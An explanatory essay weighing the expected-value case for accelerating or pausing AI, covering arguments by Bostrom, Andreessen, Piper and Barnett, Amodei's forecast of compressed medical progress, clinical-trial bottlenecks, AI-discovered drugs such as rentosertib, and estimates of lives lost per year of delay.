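# Forgone benefits and expected-value arguments for accelerating AI

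## What is the case that delaying AI costs lives?

Arguments for accelerating artificial intelligence (AI) often start from its forgone benefits, meaning the good that people miss while they wait for more capable AI. Medicine is the main example. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could find treatments for much of what kills these people, each day of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented. Economists call this kind of loss an opportunity cost, meaning what someone loses by not taking the better alternative.

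The debate concerns both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Either might speed up medical research enormously, but many researchers fear that either might escape human control. The worst outcome they fear is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

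Any deaths caused by delaying AI would occur later, in the period when cures would otherwise have been available. People who die this week would die under any policy, because the cures do not exist yet. Suppose that treatments for most fatal conditions would arrive at the start of 2040, and that a pause moves them to the start of 2041. The pause would then cause the deaths of people who die during 2040 of something the treatments would have cured. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. That is an upper limit on deaths caused by the pause, since it includes deaths that no treatment would have prevented.

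The question became practical in 2026. In August, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads its rival Anthropic, called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed.

### The argument as a sum

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let p be the catastrophe probability, here the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone. Let B be the benefit if the launch goes well and L the loss if it goes badly. Launching has the higher expected value when

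(1 − p) × B > p × L

For example, a person might expect to live another 40 years without advanced AI (L). A successful launch would add 10 years (B), and a failed one would kill the person at once. If the probability of failure (p) is 5%, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 years and the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 years. Launching then adds 7.5 years on average, which is the opportunity cost of refusing. If p is 30%, the expected gain is 7 years and the expected loss is 12, so refusing is better by 5 years. The break-even risk, at which the expected gain and loss are equal, is 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

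Many popular comparisons count the risks of AI but leave out the benefits. "The costs of caution", a 2023 post by the journalist Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, discussed the harm that delaying AI could do. One reader replied with an analogy from the technology critic Tristan Harris, which asks whether you would board an airplane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone on board. Another reader objected that nearly everybody would refuse those odds for a trip to some random country, but answers would be more mixed if the plane flew to a place without scarcity, conflict or disease. A third pointed out that the passengers would have only a chance of reaching such a place.

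The third reader's correction is that AI might kill nobody and still fail to deliver the cures. If a safe launch has only a 50% chance of bringing the extra 10 years, B falls to an expected 5 years, and the break-even risk in the example drops from 20% to about 11%.

The answer also depends on whose lives are counted. People who hold a person-affecting view count only effects on those who exist or will exist anyway, while people who hold an impersonal view also count the lives of possible future people. The two views differ most on whether to launch now or later. Someone born in 2500 would have the cures whether they arrived in 2040 or 2050, so counting that person adds almost nothing to B. But extinction would prevent that life and all the others after it, so counting them makes L enormous. If B stays at 10 years and L becomes a thousand times larger, the break-even risk in the example falls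 from 20% to 0.025%. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, but in a 2003 paper he argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

### Never, later, slower or faster

"Delaying AI" can mean several things, and a sum that settles one of them may be silent on the rest.

Never building superintelligence would give up all of its benefits. Bostrom's simplest model compares this choice with launching at once, and finds that people alive today could gain life expectancy from a launch even at a very high risk of extinction. Few people defend a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, call for a worldwide prohibition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence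 eventually, after a very long delay.

A fixed pause, meaning a deliberate and temporary halt, forfeits only the benefits that would have come during it, and if it works it lowers p. The right test therefore compares the fall in p, multiplied by L, with the lives lost during the pause. Matthew Barnett (2026) gives a case on each side in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. (Longtermists hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter most.) He would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one point.

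Rough numbers support Barnett in both cases, if only the eight billion people now alive count. Cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million expected lives, far more than the 62 million or so who die in a year. Cutting it by one point would save 80 million, far fewer than the roughly 620 million who would die in a decade at the present rate. Barnett writes of nearly a billion deaths, which looks high, but his conclusion would hold with a much lower figure. Most real proposals lie between his two cases, where the result depends on how much a year of waiting improves safety, which nobody has measured.

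Policies can slow AI progress without halting it. Bostrom observes that export restrictions on chips, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers would all probably slow AI a little, even though people propose or oppose them mainly for other reasons. If delay means that more people die, assessments of these policies should count those deaths too.

Active acceleration means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. This is a stronger position than opposing a pause, since a person can believe that a pause would cause too many deaths and still find the current pace fast enough. Writers on both sides tend to conflate the two. In a comment on Barnett's essay, titotal pointed out that an "accelerationist", taken literally, must think AI is currently moving too slowly, and asked how fast it should go and what should change. titotal found the position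 odd for Barnett, who argues that societies make technologies safe by using them and fixing what goes wrong, because such learning is harder when change is very fast.

### Who has made the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bluntest version in June 2023. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published on the website of his firm, a16z, he wrote that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". His reason, in a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, is that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no evolved drive to compete for survival. In the terms of the formula, Andreessen sets p at about zero, which leaves almost no risk to weigh against AI's benefits.

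Four months later, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also listed "existential risk" and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that new technologies should prove safe before people adopt them, as enemy ideas. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, listened to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's next expert forum on AI that month.

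A critic at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question is partly fair, since people who want a pause usually have the most powerful general-purpose systems in mind. But those systems may be the ones that would do the most for medicine, so pausing them could still cost lives.

The word "murder" adds a claim about blame that the expected-value calculation does not contain. The calculation gives equal weight to a death that somebody causes and a death that somebody fails to prevent. Most people, and most courts, treat them differently. A cancer patient may sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but has no claim against a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Andreessen's defenders could answer that a government that forbids research is more like a man who holds a surgeon back by force than like the retired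 scientist. This dispute does not change the number of deaths, so someone who rejects the word "murder" still has to decide how many such deaths to accept for a safer launch.

The other prominent advocates disagree with Andreessen about the danger. They include a real risk of catastrophe in their calculations, but differ on how large it is or what to weigh against it.

Piper responded to calls in 2023 for a moratorium on AI development, after a Twitter user objected that a moratorium would have victims. She thought the objection deserved full consideration. She wrote that about 150,000 people die each day, that good enough medical technology could in principle prevent nearly all of these deaths, and that five million families a year bury a child under five. She thought AI systems able to do the work of human scientists could provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions of leading biomedical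 researchers, instead of tens of thousands. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she believed faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer.

She still wanted AI developers to slow down because she thought the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe was too high. She objected to cautious people who talk as if the world were running this risk for trivial toys. One reader of the post, who had thought about the question while his wife was dying, also favored caution.

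Barnett considers much the same benefits but reaches the opposite policy conclusion. He grants that the death of everyone now alive would be an absolute disaster, and that a large enough cut in the risk would justify some delay. But he thinks the probability of extinction directly caused by AI is very low, and he doubts that waiting would make it much lower. His case rests heavily on those two estimates. A reader who agrees with Barnett about disease and poverty could still favour a pause if they put the risk at 20% and believed that a few years of research could halve it.

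He also points out that optimists and pessimists both assume AI could become extraordinarily capable. Nearly every story in which AI kills everyone requires such a system. Yudkowsky, for instance, has described an AI that quickly invents molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Technology of that kind could also cure ageing. Piper makes the same observation. Sceptics who dismiss the cures as fantasy because they think AI will never be that capable must therefore dismiss most of the danger as well. The shared assumption does not make the two outcomes equally likely, since a system able to cure ageing might never do so.

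Bostrom disagrees with several writers on AI risk who have compared developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. A player can walk away unharmed by declining to pull the trigger, but Bostrom thinks humanity has no such safe option. In response to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, he replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since most people who have ever lived are already dead and the rest will die within decades.

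Bostrom proposes instead a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, how much the patient cares about distant years compared with near ones, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available soon. Bostrom finds a counterpart to each factor in the decision about AI. The prospect of a better surgeon, which corresponds to progress in safety research, is why even a patient who is sure to want the operation may do well to postpone it.

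His conclusion is therefore less simple than Andreessen's. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course for people now alive is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that nobody fully controls the timing, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

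## Could AI compress decades of medical progress into a few years?

How much people lose by waiting for advanced AI depends on how quickly it could produce cures. The best-known estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had earlier worked in biology and neuroscience. He predicted that AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He expected medicine in that period to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan.

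Amodei's essay describes a world in which everything goes right with AI, so it estimates how large the benefit would be but not how likely it is. He calls his predictions guesses and says he used no rigorous method to produce his list of cures.

### Amodei's argument

The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, a term Amodei prefers to AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, restates the other properties. The system can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. It works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and its developer can run millions of copies. The first essay summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

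Millions of AI geniuses would not make research millions of times faster, because research also depends on other inputs. Economists call the extra output from adding more of one input, while the others stay the same, its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days, because it would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He also disagrees that it would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much sooner.

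Biology has many such shortages. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies in people years or decades. Good data are scarce too. Amodei, who once measured proteins in bulk, says such data miss a great deal, including which types of cell the proteins came from. Human metabolism is so interconnected that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Clinical trials add regulation and paperwork. Amodei grants all of this but expects AI to loosen most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces a study in live animals.

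Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a human biologist does. It would choose experiments, direct robots or human assistants to carry them out, and invent new ways of measuring things. Many biologists object that AI cannot make poor data better, but they think of AI as a tool for analysing data.

### Why tenfold?

Amodei thinks a very small number of discoveries, which he estimates at about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them are tools that let researchers measure or change living things precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. If AI raised the rate of these discoveries tenfold, biologists would make as many in 5 to 10 years as they now make in 50 to 100.

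His evidence that intelligence is the scarce input comes from the history of these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects also tend to start small, with little money and few outsiders who believe in them. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once.

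Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Researchers who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which help them make another. And an idea that looks obvious in hindsight may have been one of many that seemed equally promising, most of which failed when tested. If so, finding the good one takes experiments as well as insight.

To get from ten times as many discoveries to ten times as much progress, Amodei assumes that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. If major discoveries instead accounted for half of progress and everything else continued at its present pace, overall progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and 50 to 100 years of it would take about 9 to 18 years.

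He stops at tenfold because some steps have to happen in order and experiments take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years of progress in ten is the same average speed as 100 in one, his doubt is about the delay at the start. Experiments and new instruments take a minimum time and need several rounds of improvement. Hardly any rounds fit into a single year, but over ten years thousands of projects could complete theirs in parallel.

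Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In the thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one commenter saw no reason why AI should stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says that AI will probably help build better AI. Amodei expects this to matter less than people imagine, because the other shortages would still hold research back.

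### How the slowest step limits the speed-up

To develop a drug, researchers first pick a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, then find a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety in a small group, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III trials test it on many more patients for longer. AI may speed up the early research far more than the trials.

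Let f be the fraction of the development time that nobody can shorten, and suppose that AI makes everything else s times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

However large s becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/f. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run with extra processors. For a ten-year programme with six years of trials, f is 0.6, so the speed-up is at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

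| Research before trials | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (no AI) | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 0.4 years (ten times as fast) | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
| Instant | 6 years | 6 years | 1.7 |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 7.1 |

Real programmes may have even less to gain from faster research. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, cites an estimate that the three phases of clinical trials take 10.8 years on average for cancer drugs, and that fewer than 5% of drugs pass all three. *AI in Drug Discovery*, another 2026 review, puts the usual time from choosing a target to phase I at 3 to 6 years. On those figures, a cancer drug would arrive only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast even if the work before phase I took no time.

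The limit matters more when a cure takes several attempts. Amodei allows for "a few tries", with researchers learning from each one. If research were ten times as fast but trials took as long as they do now, three successive ten-year attempts would take about 19 years instead of 30, still well beyond the 5 to 10 years he forecasts. If trials took only one year, the three attempts would take about four years, and his forecast would be possible. The compressed 21st century therefore requires much shorter trials as well as faster discovery.

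Running more programmes in parallel increases the number of new drugs but does not shorten the 6.4 years a patient waits for any particular one. If one programme in ten succeeds, starting ten a year eventually yields about one new drug a year, and starting a hundred yields about ten.

But patients usually need just one drug that works, not a particular one, so parallel programmes help a great deal. If developers try one drug after another, each with a 10% chance of success, they will need ten attempts on average, or a century at ten years each. If they try ten at once, the chance that at least one succeeds within the first ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This assumes that the attempts fail independently, but ten drugs based on the same mistaken theory of a disease will probably all fail.

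More programmes also need more patients, doctors and trial sites. If AI produces candidate treatments faster than hospitals can test them, a backlog will form. Pausing AI development for a year would then delay fewer cures than it would without the backlog, because hospitals would still have older candidates to test.

### Could trials take less time?

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows many trials, but thinks much of the delay occurs because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A trial of a drug with a large effect would need fewer patients.

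This is consistent with the statistics of trials, which need fewer patients when a drug works better. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing two groups needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. That is about 400 patients per group for a weak drug (d = 0.2) and about 16 for a strong one (d = 1). Regulators can also move faster when the benefit is obvious. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and arguably should have approved in about two. He concludes that about a year per drug is realistic for very effective treatments.

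So many people were catching COVID that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups appeared within months. Most treatments will lack that advantage. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could not show a benefit until untreated participants began to fall ill, however large the drug's effect. Small trials also miss rare harms. To be 95% confident that a side effect affects fewer than one person in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 participants without a single case.

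Drugs against ageing would take the longest to test. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without yet knowing it. He hopes that better experiments on cells and animals, or computer simulations, will predict what happens in people, reducing the need for long trials. At first, such predictions would need checking against long trials. Once a medicine exists, he expects few further obstacles, because effective medicines generally come into use more reliably than many other technologies.

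### The biologists' objections

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei from Asimov Press, McCarty calls the vision inspiring but doubts that biology is ready to make full use of such an AI. He leaves clinical trials aside and looks at earlier laboratory work, which the bottleneck calculation treated as easy to speed up. He thinks the obstacles there are mostly physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli*, which does much of this copying, divides about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day.

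Biologists also know too little for an AI to replace experiments with reasoning. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli* without testing it. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, from mice, about 40% died as newborns, while the rest survived and looked entirely normal. Other proteins can often do the job of a missing one, which makes the effect of a change hard to predict from the genes alone.

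Many researchers hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace experiments on real cells. McCarty shares this hope but argues that AI could speed up experiments only after experiments have supplied the data to train it. Most current methods capture a cell at a single moment, and each measures only a small fraction of its molecules.

Amodei's main answer is that AI would run the experiments as well as interpret them. It could choose more informative ones, carry out many at once and invent better instruments. McCarty's own proposals give this answer some support. He suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, and making DNA synthesis a hundred times cheaper. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Clever researchers might solve problems like these.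 But developing the new tools would take part of the 5 to 10 years, and faster bacteria would save only a day or two per experiment.

Laboratory work also depends on noticing things that nobody planned to measure. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose team needed six months to find out that a project kept failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to spot an oily film on a dish. Two years after Amodei's essay, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots were still far from doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Until robots can do those tasks, millions of virtual biologists would have to rely on a limited number of people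 to do them.

### Drugs that AI has helped to discover

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the AI drug that has gone furthest in its class. The disease scars the lungs and has no known cure. Insilico Medicine's AI systems helped choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's 2024 account, reports that going from target to a candidate ready for further testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives 3 to 5 years as typical. On these figures AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself.

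After a phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, rentosertib entered a phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Patients tolerated the drug, and the rare side effects included liver damage and diarrhoea.

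The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3, a difference of about 119, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The *TechBio 3.0* review puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have changed the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

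A phase III trial is now testing whether the effect is real and lasts. The plan is to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, follow them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III under favourable conditions. That would put approval around 2030, and this last stage alone would take at least twice as long as the 18-month AI-assisted search.

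According to Insilico, rentosertib is the first drug to reach phase III that generative AI both discovered and designed. If that is correct, no such drug has yet completed phase III, the stage that normally comes before approval.

Broader figures show a similar contrast between designing molecules and curing patients. Jayatunga and colleagues examined 75 compounds that came from companies built around AI and had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found that 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase I, or about 88%, and 4 of 10 in phase II. The usual success rates are 40 to 65% in phase I and about 40% in phase II.

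*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains why AI might help in phase I but not phase II. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on whether researchers have understood the disease. The choice of projects may also explain the phase I results. Bender and colleagues, whom the review cites, note that most AI programmes work on well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are rarer anyway.

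The sample is also very small. Four of 10 drugs succeeded in phase II, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, and AI could be making drugs much more or much less likely to work. If the observed rates held up, 35% of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with 16 to 26% of other drugs. Developers would then get more successful drugs from the same number of trials, but each trial would take as long as before.

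Individual failures fit the pattern. The company Recursion found limited efficacy in trials of its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, reports that the developers of DSP-1181 dropped it after phase I, although it appeared safe.

These drugs came from systems much narrower than Amodei's virtual biologist, so their record cannot refute his forecast. It does suggest that the hardest part is understanding diseases well enough to choose the right targets. Amodei expects intelligence to help most with this kind of problem, but the phase II results do not yet show that it does. Whether better specialised systems could produce the cures without anything like superintelligence is a separate question.

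### Anthropic's enzyme claim

By 2026, general-purpose AI models were doing some biological research with little supervision. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported that two versions of the company's Claude model designed proteins for 15 targets from little more than initial instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked, though success rates ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others.

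In September, Anthropic made the larger claim that Claude had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). According to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026), researchers asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of them in 21 hours and wrote detailed reports on the 20 most promising. Anthropic says this kind of analysis would take an expert weeks or months.

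One copy found a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR has a similar row. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the arrangement around its gene appeared to be new. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules. They named the system ART. Its function is unknown, and no outside scientists had reviewed the paper when the finding was announced. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council it might be a new way to edit genes.

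Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched it. He told Scripps News that his unpublished doctoral work contained "essentially the same finding", and that he had put drafts of it into his private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he could not prove it. He says information about the work may have reached the model through its training, but thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and guidance to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

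On either account, ART is weak evidence that AI can make major discoveries alone. If the model had learned of Mestre's work, it may have recognised an existing finding instead of making a new one. If experts guided the search closely, they used their own judgement for part of the work that Amodei expects AI to do. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks that AI is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at making an imaginative breakthrough. The evidence that the search was fast is stronger, and searches of this kind could still help biologists a great deal.

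Even if Claude found ART unaided, a treatment would be a long way off. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in the 1980s without knowing what they were for. They learned to use CRISPR to edit genes about 25 years later, and it took roughly another decade for regulators to approve the first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Amodei attributes the first delay largely to a lack of insight, which more intelligence might have supplied. Much of the second delay was time spent turning the method into a treatment and testing it in patients.

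## What would one year of delay cost in lives and income?

Nobody knows how many people would die because of a one-year delay in advanced AI, but defensible guesses run from about 1 million to more than 40 million. The upper limit is roughly 62 million, the number of deaths a year implied by Bostrom's daily figure. The true number would be lower because medicine cannot prevent every death, AI might not find every cure, some patients would never receive the cures, and ordinary research would have found some of those cures anyway.

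### Who dies, and of what

Other counts are close to Bostrom's. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) that 61 million people died in 2023. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates 60.0 million for the same year. The yearly number is rising as the world's population grows and ages, and IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections, now shows 63.1 million.

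The Global Burden of Disease study also counts life-years lost. For each death, it counts how many more years a person of that age could expect to live if death rates were as low as in the healthiest countries.

| Cause of death, 2023 | Deaths (millions) | Life-years lost (millions) | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-communicable diseases | 44.8 | 1,035 | 23 |
| – cancers alone | 10.6 | 267 | 25 |
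| Infections, childbirth, newborn disorders and malnutrition | 10.3 | 553 | 54 |
| – newborn disorders alone | 1.6 | 146 | 90 |
| – malaria alone | 0.7 | 49 | 73 |
| Injuries | 4.9 | 221 | 45 |
| All causes | 60.0 | 1,809 | 30 |

Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, cause three-quarters of all deaths and are the diseases for which medicine most needs new discoveries. Counting life-years rather than deaths gives more weight to the deaths of children. Cancers kill more than six times as many people as newborn disorders, but account for less than twice as many lost life-years.

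The figures for single causes are less certain than the total. According to WHO, countries reported a cause for only about a third of the deaths in 2023, so researchers estimate the causes of the rest with statistical models. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives a range of about 260,000 to 1.26 million deaths from malaria.

The average age at death was 63.4 years in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990. It was 80.9 for women in rich countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa, where many of the dead are small children. Worldwide, 4.67 million children under five died that year, according to The Tribune's *Non communicable diseases drive two thirds of global deaths*. But people aged 80 or over, who accounted for 17% of deaths in 1995, are projected to account for more than half by the late 2050s, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024).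 The later advanced AI arrives, the larger the share of preventable deaths that will be among very old people, who would gain few extra years unless AI also slowed ageing.

### Why most of the loss would come later

In Bostrom's model, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched, so a one-year delay means a full year of preventable deaths. But in practice, treatments would arrive one by one and spread slowly.

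Suppose that the number of deaths AI prevents each year rises by 500,000 a year for 20 years and then stays at 10 million. If AI were delayed by a year, about 500,000 more people would die in each of those 20 years. After that, the delay would cause no further deaths, because AI would prevent 10 million a year either way. The total loss is again 10 million lives, but only 2.5 million of those deaths fall in the first five years.

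In general, if prevented deaths level off at A a year, a delay of D years eventually costs

D × A lives

A longer climb does not change this total, but it gives other researchers more time to find the same treatments without advanced AI. If they would have prevented a quarter of the same deaths during the climb, the loss in the example drops from 10 million lives to 7.5 million.

Ordinary progress cut the world's age-adjusted death rate by 30.5% between 2000 and 2023, or about 1.6% a year. Another 20 years at that pace would cut it by a further 27%. But the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects slower gains in life expectancy. Global life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, to 73.3, and is projected to rise by about four more years, to 77.4, by 2054.

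The loss would also be smaller if hospitals used the year to clear a backlog of older drug candidates or prepare for more trials.

### Three illustrative cases

The estimate of A multiplies 62 million deaths by four shares: the share of deaths that medicine could in principle prevent, the share of those that AI would prevent, the share of people the treatments would reach, and the share of deaths that ordinary research would not have prevented. The percentages below are illustrative, and all three cases assume that AI itself causes no catastrophe.

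| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Preventable in principle | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of those that AI would prevent | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of people reached | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share that ordinary research would miss | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| **Lives lost per year of delay** | **1.3 million** | **10.4 million** | **42.9 million** |
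| Lives lost per day of delay | 3,600 | 28,500 | 118,000 |
| Extra years per person saved | 5 | 23 | 30 |
| **Life-years lost per year of delay** | **6.5 million** | **240 million** | **1.3 billion** |

The high case is 33 times the low one, mostly because the share of deaths that AI would prevent rises from 10% to 90%. It is also the share with the least evidence behind it. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed research published up to the end of 2024. In about half of the health studies, researchers expected AI's effects to be mainly positive, but two-thirds of all the health studies were conceptual, meaning that they were based on theory rather than measurement.

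Counting life-years widens the gap between the low and high cases from 33-fold to about 200-fold, because medicine can only postpone a death and the high case assumes a longer postponement. The low case assumes five extra years per person, since a patient cured of cancer at 82 may die of a stroke at 87. The middle case uses 23 years, the average lost per death from non-communicable disease, and the high case uses 30, the average for all deaths. The last two figures are generous because they assume that survivors would be as healthy as anyone else their age.

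The table's life-year estimates would be far too low if AI defeated ageing. Bostrom supposes that people would then keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. At that life expectancy, each year of delay in the middle case would lose nearly 15 billion life-years, about 60 times as many as in the table, although the number of deaths would be the same. Much of the disagreement about the losses from delay is therefore about whether AI would cure individual diseases or ageing itself.

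### Treatments that do not reach people

The share of people reached could easily be below 70%, because many people still die of diseases that medicine can treat or prevent cheaply. In 2023, diarrhoeal diseases killed 1.1 million people, though clean water prevents most cases and a solution of sugar and salts saves most patients. Tuberculosis killed about 910,000 people infected with strains that standard antibiotics can cure. Malaria killed 670,000, despite bed nets and effective drugs, and measles killed 144,000, about 60 years after the first vaccine.

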